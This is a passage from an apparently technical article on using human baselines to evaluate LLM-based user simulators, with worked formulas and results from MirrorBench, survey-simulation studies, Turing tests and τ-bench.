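M and H are the two groups' values. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a match of only 6.7. People matched each other less closely on communication style (87.4) than on any other group of features. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, the highest style score was 60.8, and GPT-4o scored 31.5.

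The coefficient compares group averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. A judge's similarity score compares one conversation with another, so agreement between people may be much lower by that measure. A developer therefore can't use the 87.4 as a ceiling for a judge, and needs to have the judge score pairs of individual conversations instead.

This baseline takes a lot of work because someone has to hold a second conversation for every goal, which would mean 795 new conversations for all of MirrorBench. The people are also playing a part, and someone paid to return an imaginary kettle may be more patient than a customer with a broken one. Zhou's participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language, so a more varied group might have matched less closely.

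Quality checks can also make people look too alike. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as careful role-play. In a test on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If the judge tends to reject blunt or erratic people, the baseline leaves out some of the behaviour it is supposed to capture.

The instructions matter too. Tasks written for a simulator often prescribe a personality, such as a mysterious customer who doesn't want to reveal much. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes how to rewrite such tasks for human participants by keeping every objective and constraint that affects success but removing the prescribed personality, so that people can phrase things and react in their own way.

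A similar choice arises in MirrorBench, where the proxy gets a description that includes the original user's tone and persona. If a second person gets the same description, the baseline measures how well people can imitate a stranger. If the second person gets only the goal, the baseline measures how much people naturally differ, but the proxy has an advantage because its description includes the tone it has to match. A fair comparison requires giving the proxy and the second person the same information.

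### One person on two occasions

People don't repeat themselves exactly, so a person's consistency over time can serve as the standard for a simulation of that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, applied this idea to simulations of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered surveys. The researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. Two weeks later, the participants took the surveys again, and the researchers calculated:

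normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the simulation matches / share that the person repeats

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study of attitudes, the simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, while people asked again repeated 81.25% of their own. This gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology.

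This ratio uses people's own consistency as an upper reference point but has no lower one. Random guessing would match 27.03% of the answers, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The interview-based simulations cover 77% of the distance from random guessing to people's own consistency.

A lower anchor affects the interpretation even more for five economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. The 2024 version reports a normalised correlation of 0.66. In a later version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues also give the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, so the information about each person was of practically no benefit.

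The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A simulation that always answers yes matches the person 80% of the time, for a ratio of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. The ratio is above 1 because the simulation's answers don't vary as the person's do.

Later studies also compare how consistently simulations repeat their own answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, reports a consistency of 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.7, where 1 means perfect repetition. The human figure, pooled from published studies, is 0.78, so both models' simulated respondents are too consistent.

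*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) divides a simulation's consistency by that of people who answered the same survey twice. It treats ratios both above and below 1 as errors when choosing simulation settings.

This baseline requires people to answer a second time, and some never come back. The gap between the two occasions also affects the result, because a changed answer may reflect carelessness or a real change of mind, and a longer gap gives people more time to change their minds. Bang and colleagues use a gap of ten days for one survey and two years for another.

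In conversations, people also learn from the first attempt. A customer who returned the kettle last week knows that the assistant will ask for the order number, and may now put it in the opening message. A long gap between attempts reduces this effect but leaves more time for other changes.

Two conversations with the same person will usually be more alike than conversations with two different people, so a same-person baseline sets a higher standard. It suits a proxy that has to stand in for a particular person. A proxy that represents customers in general only needs to be as close to a given customer as another customer would be.

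### Different people matched by topic

A developer who can't recruit people can look for pairs of users with similar goals in existing data. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million real chats. They matched each one with another user's conversation that had a similar goal by comparing embeddings of the goal descriptions. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar.

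The researchers then compared how common different kinds of behaviour were in the two sets of conversations. On their measure, 0 means every kind is equally common in both. The two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator closest to real users on coding, differed from them by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing.

These people had real goals and weren't paid to act, but the goals of the users being compared were only similar. One user might want to sort a list in Python and the other to remove duplicates from it, so their messages differ partly because their problems do. This matters little when a developer compares thousands of conversations as a group, but when a judge compares them two at a time, it makes the human baseline too low. A proxy with exactly the same goal as the first person could then score higher than a second person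 because of that shared goal, even if it sounds no more human.

### Two runs, two personas or two models

Proxies can easily repeat a task, so a distinct-pair baseline for a proxy takes little work beyond the judging. The simplest version gives the proxy the same description twice and compares the two conversations. At MirrorBench's temperature of 0, the conversations would be nearly identical, so the result would be close to that of a self-comparison. To measure a proxy's natural variation, a developer has to use the temperature at which the proxy will run in practice.

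Comparing two personas shows whether a proxy can play different people. Bang and colleagues tested this with survey respondents, each described by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Simulated respondents of the same party gave less varied answers than real ones. The standard deviation was 91% of the human value for Qwen3.8-27B on one survey and only 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model they tried.

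Park and colleagues compared simulations based on personas with a generic simulation given no information about the person. In the later version, simulations based on demographic details gave the same answer as the generic one 75% of the time, but matched the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. A developer could run the same check on a user proxy by comparing its conversations with those of a proxy given the goal but no persona.

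Comparing two models shows whether different proxies behave alike, which matters if a developer treats agreement between them as confirmation. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with one another on both tasks, and their measure of difference was below 0.10 in 30% of the 552 comparisons. Qwen3.5-122B differed from the other simulators by 0.14 on average, but from real users by 0.387 on coding and 0.579 on writing. An assistant may do well with several such proxies because they all lack the same difficult behaviour.

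UserLM-8b, which was trained to write like a user, differed most from the other simulators, at 0.41. Mixing simulators that behave differently can bring the results slightly closer to real users. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played a random half of the coding users, the difference from real users was 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaves similarly to Gemma 4 31B but is less realistic, and adding it to Gemma made the result worse than Gemma's alone.

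### Variety and noise

High agreement between a proxy's runs can mean that every simulated customer sounds the same, so it doesn't necessarily show reliability the way it would for a measuring instrument. Testing an assistant on 1,000 such customers is in effect testing it on the same customer 1,000 times.

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may contribute to this. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, tested simulations on 20 datasets of human behaviour, and the best model scored 40.80 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions improved the simulations on questions where most people agree, but made them worse where people's answers vary. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues also found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users before its chatbot training than after.

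Raising the temperature seems an obvious cure, but it adds the wrong kind of variety. Real people differ from one another and stay fairly consistent themselves. A high temperature makes each simulated person inconsistent. Bang and colleagues separate the two with a ratio:

consistency = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

If the variance between personas is 3 and the average variance within a persona is 1, the consistency is 0.75. Raising the variance within each persona to 3 makes the answers as a whole more varied, but lowers the consistency to 0.50.

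The researchers tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and invented life stories. On a survey that people had answered twice within ten days, these methods left Qwen's consistency at 33 to 59% of the human level. The simulated answers appeared to change about twice as much as real people's did.

Bang's group also measured how far the correlations between answers to different questions were from those among real people. Two separate samples of people differed by 1.10, while the simulations differed from people by 1.46 to 1.87. When the researchers forced each persona to be as consistent as a person, the error rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, which means that much of the simulations' apparent realism had come from random answers.

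Their own method gives each persona lasting traits, such as an interest in politics and particular disagreements with its party. The error was 1.68 at 95% of human consistency. The equivalent for user proxies would be to give each simulated customer a typing style and level of patience that stay fixed for the whole conversation.

Instructing a proxy to behave more like a person can also make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, express uncertainty and reveal information gradually. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

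### Combining the three averages

A developer who has similarity scores for pairs of people, pairs of proxy runs, and pairs of one person and one proxy can combine them:

distance = HH + PP − 2 × HP

In this formula, HH is the average similarity between two different people's conversations, PP is the average similarity between two separate runs of the proxy, and HP is the average similarity between a person's conversation and a proxy's. HH and PP are therefore different from MirrorBench's self-comparisons.

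The formula has the same form as the energy distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which Bang and colleagues use for survey answers:

energy distance = 2 × E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

X and X′ are two random people, Y and Y′ are two random simulated people, d is the distance between two people's answers, real or simulated, and E is the average. If we define distance as 1 minus similarity, the formula becomes 2(1 − HP) − (1 − HH) − (1 − PP), which simplifies to HH + PP − 2HP.

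If a proxy behaves exactly like the population of users, it makes no difference whether a conversation comes from a person or the proxy. All three averages are then equal, and the distance is 0. The invented numbers below show what the formula adds to the raw similarity:

| | HH | HP | PP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Proxy B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

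Both proxies' similarity to people is only 0.05 below the human baseline. But proxy B's conversations are far more like one another than people's are, so its distance is more than three times proxy A's.

A less realistic proxy can even score higher on similarity to people. Suppose 60% of users are terse and 40% are chatty, and the judge scores a pair of conversations 1 if their styles match and 0 if they don't. Two random users match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², so HH is 0.52. A proxy with the same mix of styles also has an HP and a PP of 0.52, so its distance is 0. A proxy that is always terse has a higher HP, 0.60, but its PP is 1 and its distance is 0.32.

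If HH and PP used self-comparisons instead of distinct pairs, both would be about 1, and the formula would reduce to 2 × (1 − HP), which just restates the raw score and doesn't measure variety.

To collect the scores, a developer needs two people and two proxy runs for each goal. These give one human pair, one proxy pair and four mixed pairs. Showing the judge each pair in both orders takes 12 judgements per goal, or 2,400 for 200 goals.

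The result is less precise than any one of the averages. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the distance is:

√(e_HH² + e_PP² + 4 × e_HP²)

If each average has an error of 0.02, this comes to about 0.05. Proxy A's distance of 0.10 is then barely distinguishable from 0, while proxy B's is clearly above it. Resampling is safer, as it is for rescaled scores. Here it should draw whole goals, because the same conversations appear in several pairs.

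### When a judge's similarity doesn't fit the formula

The energy distance works for survey answers because the distance between two sets of numbers follows strict mathematical rules, but a judge's scores need not follow those rules.

Swapping the two texts should not change their similarity. So to use this formula, a developer should replace the "real" and "proxy" labels in MirrorBench's similarity prompt with neutral ones and average the scores from both orders.

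The similarities also have to meet a stronger consistency condition, called positive semidefiniteness, which guarantees that the true distance is never negative. A judge's scores can easily break this condition. Suppose half of all users are terse and half are chatty, and the proxy always writes in a style halfway between. The judge gives 1 to two conversations in the same style, 0.1 to a terse and a chatty one, and 0.9 to a proxy conversation and one from either kind of user. Then HH is 0.55, PP is 1 and HP is 0.9, so the distance is 0.55 + 1 − 1.8, or −0.25.

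A result too far below 0 to be due to chance is at least a warning. If the judge had given 0.775 instead of 0.9, the distance would have been 0, even though the proxy never writes in the style of any real user.

Even with a valid similarity, a distance of 0 is informative only to the extent that the judge detects differences. If the judge ignores spelling mistakes, a proxy that never makes any can still get 0. A judge that gives every pair 0.6 produces a distance of 0 for every proxy. A developer can check for this by calculating the distance for an obviously artificial proxy, such as one without a goal, and confirming that it is large.

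All three kinds of pairs also need to come from the same situation. In MirrorBench, the proxy imitates a particular user from a description, so a good proxy may be closer to that user than a second person would be. HP can then exceed HH, and the distance can be negative, even if the judge scores correctly. The formula fits better if the proxy and both people get only the goal.

### Word variety in standard deviations

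MirrorBench already uses the spread of human behaviour for three measures that need no judge. They describe how varied a user's words are:

| Measure | How it works | Higher values mean |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | Average share of different words in a moving window of 50 words | More variety |
| HD-D | Expected share of different words in a random sample of 42 words | More variety |
| Yule's K | Index of how often the same words recur | More repetition |

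Yule's K is calculated as:

K = 10,000 × (Σ i² × V_i − N) / N²

N is the number of words and V_i is the number of different words that occur exactly i times. In "the dog and the cat", three words occur once and one occurs twice, so K is 10,000 × (3 + 4 − 5) / 25, or 800. If no word repeats, K is 0. The software counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, rather than whole words.

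Hathidara and colleagues then express each result relative to the real users in the same dataset:

z = (proxy's value − human average) / human standard deviation

If people's MATTR averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a proxy with 0.90 has a z of 2, so its vocabulary is more varied than most people's. This comparison needs only one human conversation per goal, because the spread comes from different people with different goals. The standard deviation therefore includes differences between topics as well as between people, which may make a proxy's deviation look smaller than it would among people with the same goal.

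The results depend heavily on the dataset. On ClariQ, Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5 used more varied words than people did. On QULAC, where the conversations are much shorter, every proxy scored below people on MATTR and HD-D and was more repetitive on Yule's K. The proxies were closer to people on ChatbotArena and OASST1. Overall, Gemini-2.5-Pro was closest to people and GPT-4o was fairly close, while Claude-4-Sonnet tended to use more varied words than people did.

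Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro got the highest judge scores, including on QULAC, where their word variety fell short. Hathidara and colleagues interpret this as a sign that judges give more weight to intent and style than to variety. One would also expect this result from a judge that reads one conversation at a time, since it can't detect phrases that a proxy repeats across conversations. The word measures partly share this weakness, because MirrorBench calculates them within each conversation.

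The shortfall on QULAC may partly reflect length. Hathidara and colleagues warn that the human messages there are too short for the 50-word window, so MATTR becomes the number of different words divided by the total, a ratio that falls as a text gets longer. A person who replies "yes, hotels near the airport" repeats nothing and scores 1. A proxy might reply, "Yes, I am looking for hotels near the airport, and I would like the hotel to have a free shuttle." It uses 18 different words out of 20, so it scores 0.90 even though its vocabulary isn't poorer than the person's.

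An average z of 0 can also be misleading. A proxy averages 0 if all its conversations have a z of exactly 0, which is too little variation, or if they alternate between −2 and 2, which is too much. Real users' z values have a standard deviation of 1 by definition, so comparing the proxy's standard deviation with 1 shows whether its conversations differ from one another as much as people's do. MirrorBench calculates this standard deviation along with the average.

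### Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

Mehri and colleagues' test covers much more than vocabulary. A language model first describes how the user behaves in each conversation: how they make requests, respond to the assistant, provide background and express themselves, and what each message does, such as informing or asking. The researchers convert the descriptions into embeddings and sort them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. They then compare how often real and simulated users fall into each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

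JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) / M(c))

P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster c, and M(c) is the average of the two.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users matched by goal | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

UserLM-8b has the best result for writing, but it learned from WildChat conversations that overlap with the test data.

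The human baseline is useful because even a perfect simulator would not score 0, since two random samples from one population fill the clusters in slightly different proportions. For k clusters and n conversations in each sample, chance alone produces a divergence of roughly (k − 1) / (4n) with natural logarithms, or about 0.025 for 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations. The two sets of real users therefore differ by about as much as chance predicts, and nearly all of the simulators' divergence reflects a real difference.

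Some of that difference may come from the assistant, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-122B. People might have behaved differently with Qwen, but the human baseline can't show this because both sets of people used ChatGPT.

The clusters also show what a simulator gets wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way people reject a solution and ask for another, but it seldom wrote the terse, businesslike messages that real users write. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they rarely express.

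The size of the gap depends on which text is compared. When the researchers used raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and words. The ranking of simulators was more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 across different numbers of clusters and 0.80 to 0.97 across embedding models. The human baseline has to go through the same steps as the simulators, since a divergence of 0.25 could be large under one method and small under another.

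Fifteen people also confirmed that the clusters are meaningful. They looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

A proxy can match people on each behaviour separately and still combine those behaviours in ways people don't. Bang and colleagues adjusted their simulated respondents so that the share choosing each answer was the same as among real people. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were still more strongly correlated than real people's, by a factor of 1.54 for Qwen and 2.43 for Gemma. Similarly, a proxy could produce the right shares of terse and angry customers but make every terse customer angry. An assistant trained with that proxy might learn to apologise to anyone who writes a short message.

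Researchers have begun to apply such tests outside conversation. *A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* compares the distributions of real and simulated behaviour in online shopping, question answering and movement around cities. It measures diversity as well as rationality and consistency, and even the best model differed significantly from real users.

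## How do baselines change what a benchmark result says?

MirrorBench's main result is a ranking of proxies. With Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, Hathidara and colleagues place two proxies, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro, ahead of the others in human-likeness, on all four datasets and by all three judge scores. GPT-4o generally comes next, and GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B rank lower. The researchers take the agreement between the scores as a sign that the ranking doesn't depend on any one rubric.

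An appendix to the revised paper gives a different order for one of those scores. It lists the similarity scores of three proxies, averaged over three to five random seeds:

| Proxy | ChatbotArena | ClariQ | OASST1 | QULAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.610 | 0.296 | 0.618 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.239 | 0.614 | 0.351 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.445 | 0.210 | 0.490 | 0.288 |

GPT-4o is ahead of Claude-4-Sonnet on all four datasets, by 0.029 on ClariQ and by 0.063 to 0.124 on the others. The standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.016, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the lead. The claim in the main text therefore holds for Gemini but not for Claude's similarity scores.

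Gemini's lead is the safest conclusion, because it appears in every judge score and the judge, Claude, is a different company's model. The order of GPT-4o and Claude depends on what a developer needs. Similarity measures closeness to a particular person, so GPT-4o looks like the better choice for replaying recorded conversations with the original users' habits intact. Claude scores better on sounding human in general, but Claude was also the judge.

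The judge favours the proxy built on its own model over real people, but self-preference may not be the whole reason. The same judge also clearly preferred Gemini's messages to real people's on ClariQ and QULAC, and the proxies ranked in largely the same order when GPT-4o was the judge. Separating self-preference from quality would require the matched comparisons that Roytburg and colleagues use.

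### Why scores are lower on ClariQ

All three proxies score less than half as high on ClariQ as on ChatbotArena. The proxies may be worse at imitating people who are searching for something, or the people on ClariQ may be harder to match, so even another person would score low.

The second explanation is plausible for short answers. If a search assistant asks, "Are you looking for reviews?", one person may type "no" and another may type "No, I want to know which shops near me sell it." Both are ordinary replies, but a judge could easily rate them as dissimilar in style.

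The human-human control can't be used to separate these explanations, because its ceiling is close to 1 on both datasets. Similarity scores between different people with the same goal would be more useful. Suppose such pairs score 0.60 on ChatbotArena. If they score 0.26 on ClariQ, GPT-4o is about as close to people on one dataset as on the other, and its lower score on ClariQ reflects how much people differ there. If they score 0.60 on ClariQ too, GPT-4o is much worse on that dataset.

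Length can't be the whole explanation, because in the published scores all three proxies score lower on QULAC, which has the shortest conversations, than on ChatbotArena. On OASST1, where conversations are a little longer than on ChatbotArena, they score slightly higher. ClariQ and QULAC share the same kind of task, in which the user clarifies a search.

The best proxy's score is also a lower bound on what proxies can achieve. Gemini scored 0.502 on QULAC, so a proxy can imitate those users at least that well, as this judge scores it, and the lower scores of GPT-4o and Claude are partly due to their own shortcomings. On ClariQ, the best score is only 0.296 and all three are within 0.086 of each other. This could be because the people were hard to imitate or because the proxies shared a weakness. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave more like one another than like people,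 so a shared weakness is a real possibility.

### What the proxy knows about the user

The tests in which Hathidara and colleagues gave proxies only a topic phrase, or no goal at all, show how much the description of the user matters. The pairwise win rates were:

| Proxy and dataset | Full description | Topic only | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ChatbotArena | 0.499 | above 0.499 | 0.296 |
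| Claude-4-Sonnet, ChatbotArena | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.022 |
| GPT-4o, ClariQ | 0.419 | above 0.419 | 0.000 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet, ClariQ | 0.620 | 0.838 | 0.000 |

Giving the Claude proxy a topic phrase on ClariQ raised its win rate with the judge from 0% to 84%. Adding the rest of the description lowered it to 62%. In three of the four rows, the proxy did better against the person when it had less information about them.

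Claude's similarity score on ClariQ fell slightly even though its win rate rose. The researchers attribute such drops to proxies drifting from the user's goal.

The explanation fits that example, but the judge is not supposed to evaluate message content under the similarity prompt. Content may have affected the scores anyway, since one of the criteria is whether the messages suit the context. The proxy's style may also have changed, because the topic phrase leaves out the person's tone and persona as well as their goal. A fourth condition that kept the tone and persona but replaced the goal with a topic would help separate the effects of content and style.

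When measured by distance from parity (0.5), the Claude proxy on ClariQ got worse without its full description, moving from 0.120 to 0.338 above parity. Both scores then indicate that the proxy became less like the real users.

### Win rates above one half

A proxy win rate of 0.838 means that the judge can tell the two conversations apart but usually gets the answer wrong. Reversing its verdicts would identify the real person about 84% of the time, ignoring ties. Its verdicts are therefore as informative about which one is the real person as those of a judge that gives the proxy a win rate of 0.162.

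In Turing tests, the judges are people. In the three-party version, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person, so parity is 50%, as in MirrorBench's pairwise comparison. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that interrogators picked three suitably prompted AI systems as the person at least 50% of the time, and that they sometimes did worse than chance at identifying the person.

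Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from that experiment to newer models and asked which conversation was with a person. Some of the AI systems had instructions to act like an introverted, nerdy college student. The table shows how often each judge mistook the AI for the person:

| Judge | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|
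| People in the original test | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 41% |

The AI with a persona scores above parity when people judge it and below parity when either model judges it. GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, identified the human conversation in 89% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to that rate. People found the AI with a persona more convincing than a real person even though its text still contained strong evidence that a machine wrote it.

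The comparison isn't quite even, because the human interrogators had five minutes and could ask their own questions, while the models read finished transcripts. The AI systems under test were also older than the best judges, which may have seen similar text in training. GPTZero has weaknesses too. It identified the person in only 59% of pairs with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, whereas GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time.

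In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why a judge may fail to tell people from machines. The texts may contain no usable difference, or the judge may not use the difference that is there. To find out which applies, they collected answers by people and by GPT models to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding. A judge saw one human and one AI answer about the same story, and had to find the human answer in half the trials and the AI answer in the other half.

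GPT-4 usually picked the AI's answer, whether it was asked to find the AI answer or the human one. A simple statistical model that used features such as length and typing errors separated the two sources with 98% accuracy, so the texts were easy to tell apart. The AI answers were longer, and GPT-4 treated length as a sign of AI in one task and of a human in the other.

In MirrorBench, the judge picks only which user sounds more human. An easy extra check would be to have it also pick which user sounds more artificial in the same pairs. If it picks the proxy both times, the win rate is weak evidence of realism.

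Newer judges may need this check less. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 as both writer and judge, it succeeded at both tasks and did better than people. The texts were somewhat harder to tell apart than before, but the statistical model was still right 92.5% of the time. But skill at judging one kind of text may not carry over to another. In MirrorBench's judge-swap experiment, GPT-5 clearly preferred the GPT-4o proxy to real chatbot users.

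A result close to 50% also needs care, especially in a small study. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. If an undecided game counts as half a win, the machine's win rate is 0.486, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.16. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.65, so the result is consistent with parity and with a considerable difference in either direction.

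### How often real people pass

When a judge assesses one text at a time, a proxy reaches parity if it passes as often as real people do, and that rate can be far from both 50% and 100%. MirrorBench's rubric verdict works this way, so its human baseline shows what score counts as parity.

The human baseline makes the scores on the two search datasets, ClariQ and QULAC, easier to interpret. On both, Claude and Gemini come close to that baseline for the rubric verdict, according to Hathidara and colleagues. Their similarity scores on ClariQ are only 0.210 and 0.296. By these scores, the proxies sound like real users almost as often as real users do, but not much like the particular users they imitate. Self-preference can't fully account for this, since Gemini shows the same pattern as Claude. Without the human baseline, a developer might conclude from the low similarity scores that the proxies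 sound artificial.

In a two-party Turing test, a human interrogator gives the same kind of verdict, talking to one partner and deciding whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) report that after five minutes of conversation, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%.

GPT-4's 54% pass rate should be compared with the human participants' 67%, because a machine that behaved exactly like them would also pass 67% of the time. GPT-4 was 13 points short of that. A baseline of 100% would make it seem to fool people only about half the time, while a baseline of 50% would make it seem to match a person. With ELIZA's 22% as the lower baseline, GPT-4 covered 32 of the 45 points between ELIZA and people, or 71%.

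*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported similar figures from an earlier public online experiment. Real people passed as human 66% of the time, and GPT-4 with its best prompt passed 49.7% of the time. In interrogators' first games, the figures were 63% and 51%, so the gap was 12 points instead of 16. A baseline from first-time judges may therefore not be a fair comparison for results from experienced judges.

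That experiment also shows the risk of treating an old or simple system as the bottom of the scale. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, while the versions of GPT-3.5 passed 5 to 20% of the time and one GPT-4 prompt passed only 6%. An evaluator who used ELIZA as the lower anchor would give all of these GPT systems negative scores.

People don't always pass as human in speech either. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges recognised about 70% of recorded conversations between two people as human. Nine AI judges did worse overall, averaging 45% accuracy across all the recordings, and several labelled most conversations as human. A judge like that gives both real people and machines a high pass rate, so its pass rate for people is useful only alongside its scores for known machine conversations.

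### A judge that fails real people

The human baseline matters even more when the judge is a language model, because it can show that the judge is unfit for the task. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-4 judged from Turing test transcripts whether each unknown participant was human. It classified the best GPT-4 participant as human 70.9% of the time, but real people only 34.8% of the time. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of realism.

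If the scale runs from ELIZA's 0% (GPT-4 always identified it as a machine) to real people's 34.8%, the GPT-4 participant's rescaled score would be 2.04. MirrorBench would clip this to 1, hiding the fact that GPT-4 judged the GPT-4 participant to be human about twice as often as it did real people. The perfect result on ELIZA doesn't reveal this problem either, because a judge can recognise a crude chatbot every time and still be wrong about people and modern models.

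Using a second LLM judge would not have helped much. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with each other on 69% of the transcripts, but each agreed with the original human interrogators on only 44%. Both models probably relied on the same misleading features, so their agreement didn't confirm that either was right.

These judges are old, and newer results from Hager's group suggest that the best current models are far better at recognising people. Smaller models can still fail, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it picked the human conversation in 45 to 47% of the pairs in that benchmark, slightly below chance. A developer who chooses a cheap judge has particular reason to check how it scores real people.

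### Simulated customers in four countries

A human baseline can also change the result of a benchmark that needs no judge. τ-bench checks automatically whether an assistant completed a customer's request. Seshadri and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of its retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout.

They chose the tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer as well. Three tasks never succeeded, three succeeded once, and so on up to three that always succeeded. By design, the assistant's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. Its results with people were:

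| Customers | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all ages | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| United States, 18–34, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| United States, 18–34, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The assistant's overall success rates with Americans and with simulated customers differ by only about 5 percentage points, but the calibration error, which averages the gaps at each level of difficulty, is 15.1. The overall difference is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks that always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

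Part of this gap may be chance. The same five runs were used to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, and a task that would succeed 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. With more simulated runs, some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have succeeded occasionally, and some that always succeeded would have failed occasionally. Running the simulator another five times and comparing the two sets of runs would provide a proxy-proxy baseline for the calibration error, and only the error above that baseline would count against the simulator.

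Every group's results are compared with the same simulated runs, so chance in the sorting can't explain the differences between groups. Among Americans of all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. The gap in success rates was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

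A single human baseline would therefore mislead here. A company that took the 50% from simulation as a forecast would be nearly right for the average speaker of Standard American English but about 17 points too optimistic for the older speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who builds a human baseline for a judge has the same problem, because a proxy may be close to one group of people but far from another.

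On some features, though, all the human groups are closer to each other than to the simulator. Simulated customers asked a question in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerians. The simulated customers also used polite expressions in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as people did. Seshadri and colleagues could reduce the calibration error for some of the worst-affected groups by telling the simulator to be less polite.

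Simulated customers can also overstate how satisfied people would be. In their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues asked language models to talk to the assistant and rate it, and the models' ratings were often more favourable than people's. A high satisfaction score from simulated customers therefore needs a separate baseline of human ratings, even if the assistant completes the same share of tasks with simulated customers as with people.

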